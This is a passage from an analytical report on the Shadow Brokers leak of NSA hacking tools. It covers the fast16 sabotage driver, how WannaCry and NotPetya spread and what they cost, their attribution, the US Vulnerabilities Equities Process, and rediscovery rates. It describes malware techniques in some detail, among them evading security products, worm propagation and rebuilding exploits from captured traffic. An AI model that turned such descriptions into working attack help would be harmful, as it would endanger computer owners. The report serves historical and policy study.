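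A warning to Washington would explain the August release better. The group published a working sample and encrypted the rest, as a blackmailer might to make a threat believable while keeping something to threaten with. Its behaviour in April 2017 fits less well. President Obama, the supposed audience for a warning about the DNC, had left office, and releasing its best material left the group with little leverage.

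Money is a less convincing motive, because the group received only two bitcoins for exploits it could have sold privately or used itself. But it tried again in May 2017, offering to sell unreleased tools through a monthly service and threatening to publish them if nobody paid.

A wish to hurt the NSA explains more of the sequence of events than any of these motives. By Schneier's own account, the releases embarrassed the agency and damaged its ability to collect intelligence. A hostile state might have valued that damage more than a few more years of use from ageing tools that the Americans could now recognise. An individual with a grudge might also have valued the damage more, so this motive does little to identify the culprit.

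Banerjee argued that a state that stole a model would gain little from selling access to the public. The Shadow Brokers also gained almost nothing from selling the tools, but they released them anyway. A stolen model loses some of its competitive value when its developer releases a better one. The thief might then find it more useful to publish the stolen model, to hurt the developer or threaten the developer's government, and careful storage would not prevent that.

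### What researchers still find in the files

As of October 2026, American prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with the leak. Researchers have continued to make discoveries from the files. In March 2018, the CrySyS Lab, a security research group at a university in Budapest, published a study of one of the largest batches, known as "lost in translation". Another researcher later used the leaked files to identify a hacking group that nobody had publicly described before, according to Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group*.

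These finds come from a part of the dump called Territorial Dispute. NSA operators who broke into a computer sometimes found another state's implant already there. The leaked files helped them identify it and decide whether to continue or withdraw. One file listed the names of drivers, small programs that run deep inside the operating system, with advice about each. The entry for "fast16" had an unusual instruction, "Nothing to see here – carry on".

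For nine years, nobody outside government could publicly explain that entry. In April 2026, Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, researchers at the American security company SentinelOne, explained it at a conference in Singapore. While looking for early malicious software that contained Lua, a small programming language, they had found a Windows program from 2005. The developers' tools had left a line of text in the program that referred to a driver called fast16. The researchers also found the driver and matched its name to the leaked list, as SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) explains.

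Fast16 was a sabotage program that spread across a network by using weak or default administrator passwords. Before copying itself, it looked for signs of 18 security products and stopped if it found any. Its driver then watched for particular engineering programs and altered their code as the computer read it from disk, so that they produced wrong results. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine might get the same wrong result, because fast16 had probably spread there too.

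Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, programs that simulate crashes and explosions. The tampering began only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. Above that density, fast16 reduced the calculated pressures, in some cases towards 1 percent of their true values. Symantec concluded that fast16's makers wanted to disrupt the design of a nuclear weapon. SentinelOne noted that public reports on Iran's suspected weapons research had mentioned LS-DYNA.

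Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, called fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and aimed at Iran. The leaked list only partly supports this. It shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and did not want its operators to worry about it, but the NSA might have written the same note about an ally's program. The Chinese security company Antiy was hostile to the disclosure, and its *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats SentinelOne's report as a display of American power.

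Someone uploaded the main fast16 program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, nearly a decade before SentinelOne explained it. When SentinelOne published its findings, only one engine flagged the file as malicious, and with limited confidence. Outsiders therefore had a copy of a state's sabotage tool for years without recognising it, and a list stolen from the NSA helped them identify it.

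## WannaCry and NotPetya, May and June 2017

The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. WannaCry started on 12 May, 28 days after the release, and NotPetya on 27 June, 74 days after it. Other people began using the tools sooner. Four days after the release, tens of thousands of computers were running DoublePulsar, the implant that EternalBlue installed.

### The first four weeks

Anyone could count these infections from outside, because a machine with DoublePulsar on it answers a certain network message in an unusual way. Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) describes two such counts by a small security firm. The firm searched the internet for machines that accepted file-sharing connections from strangers, then sent each one the test message. It found 30,626 implants among about 5.5 million machines on 18 April and 56,586 among about 5.2 million on 21 April, so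 the infected share rose from 0.6 to 1.1 percent.

Other counts gave very different totals. The Register (2017) reported one scan that found 15,196 infections and another that found about 41,000. According to SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump*, the data firm BinaryEdge counted 106,410 on 21 April, nearly twice Below0Day's figure for the same day, and 183,107 on 24 April. Microsoft said it doubted the reports. The upward trend is more believable than any of the totals, because BinaryEdge and Below0Day each repeated their scans and found a rise of more than 70 percent over three days.

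SC Media thought it unlikely that the NSA had infected so many machines itself. Members of criminal forums were sharing the tools, and some of the early users had reason to stay quiet. One program, Adylkuzz, mined cryptocurrency for its operators on its victims' processors. The security company Cybereason found it at several Japanese customers and concluded that it was exploiting the Windows flaw before WannaCry did.

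### How WannaCry's makers got a usable exploit

The published EternalBlue was a ready-to-run program for an NSA operator's launcher, so it was awkward to build into a worm. WannaCry's makers probably got around this using code that defenders had written. According to *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Shields (2018), a researcher at the security company RiskSense posted his analysis of the exploit on 18 and 21 April. On 9 May the company published code that its staff had written after taking the NSA's program apart. The code was meant to let security testers check their clients' machines. The defence company BAE Systems later found that WannaCry's makers had probably copied at least part of RiskSense's code.

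WannaCry appeared three days after RiskSense published that code and 28 days after the leak. For the first 25 of those days, an attacker had to run the NSA's own program or analyze it themselves. RiskSense had a legitimate purpose, and others could have done the same work, but the timing suggests that someone else's analysis helped the attackers, as did the leak itself.

### How it spread

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Once running on a computer, it used the network settings to identify the addresses on the local network and tried to connect to each one. It also tried random addresses elsewhere on the internet. If one answered, it tried the neighbouring addresses, which might belong to the same organisation, and a timer kept moving it to new ranges.

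The worm then demanded $300 in bitcoin, or $600 from the second week. Jeff Greene of Symantec told Congress that it had infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries after a day, and that the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica was among the early victims (Greene, 2017, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*).

WannaCry made little money. It had no automatic way to match a payment to a victim's key, so victims who paid did not normally get their files back. Greene said that WannaCry's makers noticed a fault in the payment system and released a corrected version 13 hours after the outbreak began, too late for it to spread far. By early August, about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 in total, according to Shields. That is roughly 60 cents for each computer infected on the first day.

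### The domain that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, stopped the worm on its first day by registering a domain. After seeing reports of health service systems failing across the country, he got a copy of the program from a friend and ran it on a test machine. His *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) recounts that he saw the program try to contact a domain that nobody owned, so he registered it.

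Registering the domain was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand domains in the previous year. Malicious software often receives commands through a domain, and whoever owns the domain can count the infected machines and sometimes take control of them. WannaCry instead went ahead with its attack only if this domain did not respond, so once Hutchins owned it, each new copy that could reach it shut down.

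Hutchins did not know this until the evening. An employee who had read the code told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption, which caused some panic, and then another researcher tweeted the opposite. Hutchins ran the program again and nothing happened. He blocked its connection to the domain, ran it once more, and it encrypted the files on his test machine.

Hutchins thought the check was a badly designed trick for avoiding analysis, though some people assumed the makers had included it as an off switch. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a closed environment that answers every request for a domain, including domains that don't exist. A program can therefore be written to quit if an unregistered domain answers, since that is a sign that someone is studying it. Another malicious program, Necurs, did this with five random domains. WannaCry's makers used a single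 fixed domain, so registering it was enough to make copies all over the world quit.

The outbreak had begun at about 8 am UTC, and Hutchins's domain was live less than ten hours later. The figure of 230,000 computers therefore reflects part of a day's spread and is weak evidence of how far the worm could have gone. Symantec's products blocked it more than 22 million times on over 300,000 devices between 12 and 15 May. Greene credited "good luck" with sparing the United States a serious outbreak.

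Hutchins warned that the makers could remove the check and try again. On 15 May the security company Check Point found a new sample that contacted a different domain, and the company registered that domain too. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported roughly one connection per second from machines that the new version would otherwise have locked.

### The toll on the health service

In Britain, WannaCry disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) most, although the NHS was not a specific target. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that the attack had affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm locked staff out of devices in 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution.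 The worm also infected 595 general practices.

Five trusts had to send emergency ambulances to other hospitals. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, excluding follow-up outpatient visits, and estimated the full number at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and officials said none paid the ransom.

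The auditors' figures also give some idea of what the domain prevented. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England believed was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had machines that tried to contact the domain but were never locked. Some of these trusts may have caught the worm after Hutchins had disabled it, while at others security staff may have contacted the domain themselves.

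A year later the health department put the cost at £92 million. Public Finance's *WannaCry NHS cyber attack 'cost £92m'* (2018) breaks this down into £19 million of lost patient care, £0.5 million for extra IT help during the attack, and £72 million for IT help with recovery and repair afterwards, more than three quarters of the total. The department stressed that the figure was an estimate. If a government could only estimate the cost to its own health service, the worldwide totals, which run as high as $8 billion, deserve considerable caution.

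### The case against North Korea

Within days, Symantec linked WannaCry to Lazarus, researchers' name for the hackers who wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. It did not blame a government at that point, and said the attacks looked more like crime than a state campaign. In September 2018 the United States unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, who has not stood trial. According to Shields, Park, a programmer, worked for a front company of the North Korean government.

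Shields links the May worm to two earlier versions of WannaCry. The earliest version contained an unusual data table that investigators had also found in the hackers' tools at Sony and at several banks, where it helped disguise their communications. That version's source code was not public, so an unrelated group could not easily have borrowed it. All three versions had similar internal passwords. The ransom note in the May version seems to have been a quick edit of the previous one, since its recorded editing time was four minutes, compared with 156 for the earlier note. Somebody also used the same uncommon edition of a privacy browser to move the ransoms from the two later versions.

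Another part of the case is weaker. Someone at a North Korean internet address visited a Microsoft technical site repeatedly from 23 March, weeks before the Shadow Brokers released the exploit. Emptywheel's *In media res* objects that the FBI left out the group's 8 January advertisement of files that the NSA knew included this exploit. It argues that the advertisement makes culprits other than North Korea much more likely. But Microsoft's site covers all of its products, and the FBI did not know which page the visitor had opened, so the visits prove little either way. Someone at the same address also read the RiskSense researcher's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May, which fits the FBI's account better, although plenty of innocent people were reading it too. The shared code is independent of these visits and makes the attribution fairly strong.

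### The same ransomware without EternalBlue

Symantec found that WannaCry's earlier versions were almost identical to the May version except in how they spread, so comparing the versions is an unusually good test of what the stolen exploit contributed.

| Version | First seen in 2017 | How it spread | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 February | Stolen passwords, inside one network | One organisation, more than 100 computers |
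| 1 | 27 March | Stolen passwords, inside one network | At least five organisations |
| 2 | 12 May | EternalBlue, inside networks and across the internet | More than 230,000 computers after a day |

The early versions of WannaCry spread quickly once launched, but the attackers' preparation was slow. In February, WannaCry infected more than 100 of its first victim's computers within two minutes. Symantec reconstructed one of the spring attacks from traces on the victim's machines. The intruders installed a back door and, minutes later, ran a program that collects passwords from a computer's memory. Three days later they came back to scan for other machines, and two days after that they mapped the network, copied their tools to another computer by hand and launched the ransomware. They had to repeat that kind of work for every organisation they attacked.

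EternalBlue let the worm enter a machine without a password, so it could spread from one organisation to another without a human operator. Stolen passwords had already worked very well for spreading within a single company, so the exploit mattered mainly for spreading between companies.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the makers also had to add code that searched for new victims. But such code is easy to write and would have been useless without a way into the machines it found. Symantec may have missed some early victims, though it would have to have missed thousands of organisations to change the result. The makers may also have kept the first attacks small to test their software. Even so, a group that needed days of manual work for each victim could not have reached 230,000 computers in one day.

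The group could have tried to build its own exploit from Microsoft's patch of 14 March, because a skilled programmer can find a flaw by comparing Windows before and after the patch. At RAND's median development time of 22 days, an exploit would have been ready in early April. But the attacks that began on 27 March still relied on passwords, and when the group did adopt an exploit, it seems to have taken code that was three days old. This suggests that the group either could not build an exploit or did not think it worth doing. Without the leak, there would probably have been no global WannaCry in May 2017, and the group would have kept extorting money from a few organisations at a time.

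### NotPetya

NotPetya depended much less on the NSA's tools. It entered companies through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use to file their taxes. The attackers broke into the program's maker and hid a back door in its updates, which customers then installed. The Slovak security company ESET found the back door in updates dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The earliest came out on the same day as the Shadow Brokers' dump, so the attackers must have prepared the back door without the dump. On 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday, they used the back door to install NotPetya.

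Once inside, NotPetya could spread through either of two NSA exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. Both attacked Windows file sharing, and Microsoft's March patch blocked both. NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and tried them on other machines through ordinary Windows administration tools. The patch didn't stop this, because a computer that accepts a valid administrator password is working as intended. If an administrator had logged in to one unpatched machine, NotPetya could use that password to reach hundreds of patched ones.

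NotPetya looked for machines on the networks it was already connected to, rather than trying random addresses across the internet as WannaCry did. It spread beyond Ukraine mainly through the internal networks of companies that did business there. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore a victim's files, so in practice it was a program for destroying data. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

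Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million by an early count and later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. FedEx lost about $400 million through its European delivery business TNT Express, and the French building materials company Saint-Gobain lost about $384 million.

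The usual figure for the total is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in Wired. Greenberg also listed the losses of six large companies: the four above, the food company Mondelez ($188 million) and the consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser ($129 million). Those losses add up to less than $2.3 billion. The remaining three quarters would have to come from Ukraine and many other victims, which is possible, but a reader can't check it against the company figures.

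### How much of NotPetya would have happened anyway?

An attack on Ukraine probably would have happened without the leaked exploits. The attackers were already inside the accounting program, and password theft alone had spread WannaCry's first version through a company in two minutes. NotPetya came more than six weeks after WannaCry had given everyone a reason to install the patch, so fewer machines were still vulnerable to the exploits.

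A smaller attack gives a rough idea of what NotPetya's method could do without the NSA's exploits. On 18 May, ransomware called XData reached companies through M.E.Doc and spread inside their networks using stolen passwords but not the exploits. Its victims were mostly in Ukraine. ESET suspected that the attackers had either failed to do what they wanted or were testing for something larger. This comparison is much looser than the one between WannaCry's versions, because XData was different software from NotPetya and its operators may not have wanted it to spread further.

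The exploits must have helped NotPetya spread from machines that held no useful passwords, and in networks where administrators kept their accounts separate. There seems to be no public count of how many computers it infected by each route. So the leak made NotPetya worse by an unknown amount, and attributing the full $10 billion in damage to the Shadow Brokers overstates what the leak caused.

WannaCry is better evidence than NotPetya of what happens when a powerful intelligence service's tools reach a less capable group. Before the leak, the group behind WannaCry had managed to infect only a handful of victims. With the leaked tools, it launched a worldwide attack that it could not control well enough to collect the money. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya already had a way into Ukrainian companies and gained much less from the leak. If the attributions are right, states carried out both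 of these best-known attacks, so neither directly shows what ordinary criminals could do with the tools. Adylkuzz and several later cases are better examples of that.

### Later users

The exploits remained useful long after June 2017, and both criminals and states went on using them.

- In May 2017 researchers found EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked NSA tools. It had no off switch, but it also carried no ransomware.
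- In July 2017 APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the GRU, used EternalBlue against hotels, mostly in Europe, according to the American security company FireEye.
- From September 2017 the operators of Retefe, a program for robbing online bank accounts, used EternalBlue to spread it.
- In October 2017 the BadRabbit ransomware spread in Russia and Ukraine with the help of EternalRomance.
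- In February 2018 a RiskSense researcher adapted several of the leaked exploits to work on every version of Windows since 2000, and added them to Metasploit, where any security tester or attacker could use them.

By then EternalBlue was so notorious that people blamed it for attacks that hadn't used it. When ransomware locked thousands of Baltimore's city government computers in May 2019, the New York Times blamed the stolen NSA tool. Nicole Perlroth, one of the two reporters, acknowledged in a 2021 book that the ransomware had not spread with EternalBlue.

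## Who was to blame: secrecy, theft or missing patches

WannaCry could not have spread around the world in May 2017 without all three of these failures. The NSA had kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years, somebody had taken the agency's exploit for it, and many computer owners had not installed the patch that Microsoft released 59 days before the outbreak. People argued over which failure to blame because the remedies differ. Governments should report the flaws they find if secrecy was the problem, but if it was theft, they may keep flaws and must guard them better. If the problem was missing patches, much of the work falls to computer owners.

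### Microsoft's complaint

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed governments two days after the outbreak began. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he compared the loss to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He noted that vulnerabilities stored by the CIA had also appeared on WikiLeaks that year. Smith wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" to require governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.

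The missile comparison doesn't quite support that demand. When an army loses missiles, people ask why nobody was guarding the depot, and few conclude that the army shouldn't have missiles. To argue against stockpiling, Smith needed to show that exploits are harder to guard than missiles, or worse to lose. He could have said that a thief can copy an exploit without removing the original, and that everyone who gets a copy can make more. But a vendor can block an exploit with a patch, as Microsoft had largely done with EternalBlue before the leak.

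Microsoft also had an interest in who was blamed, since the flaw was in its own code. Smith accepted that technology companies had "the first responsibility" to deal with such attacks, but said that customers could not protect themselves unless they updated their systems.

Some victims had little chance to patch their machines. The March patch protected newer versions of Windows, and some victims were still using Windows XP, which was 16 years old, according to WGBH's *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits On Cyberweapons* (2017). Microsoft took extra steps to help the owners of unsupported systems only after the outbreak. The XP machines strengthen the case against secrecy. Microsoft supported XP until April 2014, so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it began using it, those machines could have had a patch too.

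### The case for keeping the flaw

Defenders of secrecy argue that the public benefits more from some flaws when a spy agency keeps them secret and uses them. Rob Joyce, a former head of TAO who was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, made this case in a blog post that November. He wrote of using flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The former NSA employees who praised the intelligence EternalBlue produced made a similar point about one tool.

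This benefit is hard to weigh against the damage. Hospitals can count cancelled appointments, but the NSA can't say what it learned through EternalBlue without revealing whom it spied on. This secrecy may make a good decision look bad. It also means that most people who vouch for the tool's value have used it.

The other defence is that a patch was available. It has some force, because owners who installed it promptly were safe from WannaCry, though the NSA had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Owners also had less time to act than the 59 days between the patch and WannaCry suggest. For the first 31 days, the Shadow Brokers had not yet released the exploit, so owners could not use its publication to judge that this patch was more urgent than others. Microsoft acknowledged that updating could be "a formidable practical challenge" for customers with complicated systems.

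### How the US government decides

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is supposed to weigh these interests before anything goes wrong. The government created it in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* quotes Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that in the early years only the NSA reviewed the flaws it found. Judging by how long the former employees say they used EternalBlue, the agency already had it then, so the first decision to keep it was probably the NSA's alone.

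The review board includes agencies that want to use flaws and agencies that want them fixed. Among its members are the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Zero Day describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the board's secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their own work.
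3. The agencies try to agree. If they can't, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again each year.
5. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

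The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling only selected organisations about it. An agency need not submit a flaw that it bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding, though it must tell the board's chair that it has the flaw.

The Washington Times (2017) reported that the Trump administration published a revised charter on 15 November 2017, amid concern about the loss of classified hacking tools. The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board therefore has to judge how much the public would suffer if somebody else used the flaw. Katie Moussouris,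 a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that nobody has a reliable formula for this. Even Microsoft struggles to trace every medical device or banking machine that contains some of its code.

Officials have long claimed that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through the process. The only public yearly count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The office could not say how many had since been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

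The count isn't enough to confirm the 90 percent claim, because it leaves out how many flaws the board reviewed and how many it kept. The U.S. Congress requires a fuller report each year, but it is classified. A percentage would also treat all flaws alike, so an agency could disclose dozens of minor ones, keep one as powerful as EternalBlue, and still report a high disclosure rate.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

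A government that keeps a software flaw secret is betting partly that nobody else will find it. Researchers call an independent second discovery a rediscovery or a collision, and in 2017 two groups published estimates of how often this happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of 14 years of records from a private group of exploit developers, estimated that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average. It also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the group's flaws. In a one-year period, they disclosed a median of 5.76 percent of the flaws that were not already public. The median for a 90-day period was 0.87 percent. When the whole 14 years was treated as one period, the share was about 40 percent.

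The yearly figure probably understates the risk for a newly found flaw. In the same study, a quarter of the exploits lasted less than a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A stockpile contains many of these long-lasting exploits, which lower its yearly rate.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in software makers' own records. It examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

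| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the estimate in the paper's first version, from July 2017, as 15 to 20 percent. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicates that Google's testing software created automatically, and others were one person reporting the same flaw twice. The October revision also dropped the claim that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account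 for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

RAND compared a secret collection of flaws with those that became public, whereas Herr and colleagues compared public reports with one another, mostly in the short time before a patch came out. People who report bugs to Google may well search the same code with the same automated tools, but Ablon and Bogart thought that private exploit developers look for different flaws in different ways. The NSA's collection is presumably more like theirs than like a public bug list, so the RAND rate is the better guide to it.

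Neither study could count rediscoveries that were kept secret. If a Russian service had found the EternalBlue flaw in 2014 and used it secretly, RAND's method would still have counted it as undiscovered. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk on the study, Ablon said that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Intelligence services are unlikely to share their collections for this purpose.

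The Shadow Brokers' files allow a very rough estimate of how often outsiders find vulnerabilities the NSA holds. Outsiders had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and its vendor had patched it. That is 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues warned against relying on the figure because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five represent.

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery rates as high as his group first estimated, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose any flaw the NSA holds.

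Ablon and Bogart gave two reasons why a low rate of rediscovery could favour secrecy. Software may contain so many flaws that reporting one does little good, since an attacker will use another. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few rivals will find the one the government has. But they noted that the rate is above zero, and that some people would think even a small chance of severe harm is reason enough to disclose.

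The group behind WannaCry evidently had no substitute for EternalBlue, so an earlier patch for the flaw it exploited would have protected a great many people. The idea that attackers will always find another flaw therefore doesn't fit this case well.

### Why theft is a separate risk

The chance that outsiders rediscover a flaw depends on the flaw and on how many people are looking for it, so locking a server rack or checking an employee's bag makes no difference to it. Those measures can affect the risk of theft, which depends on the holder, including how many copies it keeps and how well it watches its staff. A flaw that outsiders are unlikely to find is also one of the worst to have stolen, because its vendor probably won't have fixed it by the time a thief gets the exploit.

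Theft can also expose many more flaws at once than independent discovery does. Suppose an agency keeps 50 flaws. At RAND's rate of 5.76 percent a year, outsiders would find and disclose about three of them annually. A thief who reached the agency's files could take all 50, along with working exploits. If the chance of such a theft were also 5.76 percent a year, the average annual loss would be the same, but the agency would lose everything at once, about once in 17 years. Vendors can cope with three urgent repairs much more easily than with 50 in the same week.

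The VEP seems poorly designed to handle the risk of theft. Zero Day describes no step in which the board judges how well an agency guards the flaws it keeps secret. The members could count theft as part of the general risk to the public, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The board reviews each flaw separately, while a break-in at the NSA would threaten the whole collection. The rule for quickly reopening a decision applies once an adversary is exploiting the flaw, and by then a thief may have had the tool for years.

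A board that wanted to consider the risk of theft would also need accurate information about security, and much of that would have to come from the agency that wanted to keep the flaw. The Pentagon's 2016 audit showed that the NSA's own reports on its safeguards could be wrong. An agency that thinks its safeguards are better than they are will underestimate the risk of keeping a flaw, even if it argues in good faith.

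### EternalBlue after the patch

The longer a patch has been available, the more responsibility shifts from the agency that lost the exploit to the owners of the machines. Some of those machines will never be safe because they run products whose makers no longer issue updates. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in such products "immortal", and they recommend that vendors press customers to replace the software. Other machines belong to organisations that could install the patch and haven't. No outside scan can count all the machines still open to EternalBlue, because many are on internal networks that a scanner can't reach. A worm that gets into one of those networks by another route can still attack them.

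In May 2019 the New York Times mistakenly reported that EternalBlue was used in the ransomware attack on Baltimore. The report was easy to believe because EternalBlue was famous and had already spread ransomware, and a city government might well have old machines. But an unpatched computer shows only that an attack with EternalBlue was possible. To prove that the attackers used it, investigators would have needed to find the exploit in the ransomware, or traces of it on the infected machines that matched the time of the attack. Even a copy of EternalBlue somewhere on the city's network could have come from a different intruder.

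Even if the story had been true, Baltimore's own maintenance would have deserved much more of the blame than that of WannaCry's victims, because the city had had more than two years to install the patch. A count of attacks that used EternalBlue therefore exaggerates the harm done by the NSA's secrecy unless it accounts for how long the patch had been available before each attack.

Installing every patch has since become much harder. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 release, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI systems that search for bugs. Attackers will exploit few of these flaws, but administrators have to guess which ones. Google's researchers observed attackers exploiting only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities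 disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Owners may also have less time to patch. Google's researchers found that attackers exploited one flaw, discovered by an AI agent, within four days of its disclosure. They suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public announcements into working exploits, which the group behind WannaCry apparently did not do in 2017. Jason Healey of Columbia University expects more incidents of the older kind, in which one widespread flaw does damage everywhere. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), he recalls an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 while it patched against the SQL Slammer worm.

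The same AI tools probably make stockpiled flaws harder to keep secret. With more searching, outsiders should find these flaws sooner, so the 2017 rediscovery rates are likely too low for 2026, although neither study can show by how much. If flaws stayed secret for less time, an agency would gain less by keeping them. A thief would also gain less from an old collection, because vendors would already have fixed more of the flaws in it, but the agency's files would be no harder to steal.

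## Other states that lost hacking tools, 2014 to 2025

Two Chinese hacking groups were using copies of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The CIA, an Iranian group and a Chinese contractor have also lost secret material about their hacking, so the NSA's loss was not unusual in itself. The Shadow Brokers case was unusual because the group gave working exploits to everyone. In the other cases, a single rival got the tools, or the published files contained nothing as powerful as EternalBlue.

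### An exploit rebuilt from a recording

On 31 March 2016 hackers attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA implant that the Shadow Brokers released a year later. An hour later they attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* attributes the attacks to a group also called Buckeye, which had spied mainly on American organisations since at least 2009. The attack tool arrived through a back door that Symantec already associated with the group. Other researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, and in November 2017 US prosecutors charged three alleged members.

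Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with its own program, Bemstour, which combined two Windows flaws. One was the flaw behind EternalRomance, an NSA exploit that NotPetya's makers later used. The other was a zero-day that the NSA's published tools did not use. Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it the following March.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the NSA's code. It thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack. It found less support for two other explanations, that Buckeye got into a poorly secured NSA server or that a disloyal insider leaked the tools.

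An exploit like EternalRomance can be captured in use because it attacks by sending messages over a network. Someone who records the target's traffic gets every message in order, but not the program that produced them. A skilled programmer can then work out why the messages work and write a new program to send similar ones.

In *UPSynergy*, Lechtik and Grossman (2019), of the security company Check Point, reported signs that Buckeye had done this. They took Bemstour apart and found that its programmers had built each message by hand, using fixed values for details that normally change with every connection, such as the number identifying a user's session. The program also contained fragments of messages that it never sent, and unused text that looked like the name of somebody's computer and user account. Those leftovers make sense if the programmers were copying from a recording.

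The researchers also argued that a group with the NSA's own tools would not have needed a new zero-day. EternalRomance worked mostly on Windows 7 and older versions. The NSA could reach newer machines with a related exploit, EternalSynergy, but Buckeye had to find another flaw. This is weaker evidence than the leftovers, because a thief who had stolen only EternalRomance would also have needed another flaw. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's launcher, which suggests that it had only a few of the agency's tools but doesn't show how it got them.

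The two companies disagreed about who added an extra layer of disguise to Buckeye's DoublePulsar. Symantec thought the NSA might have, which would mean Buckeye had a later NSA version than the one the Shadow Brokers published. Lechtik and Grossman attributed the layer to Buckeye and inferred that the group wanted to hide its use of an American implant. Either way, the date of the first attack rules out the public dump as the source of Buckeye's copy.

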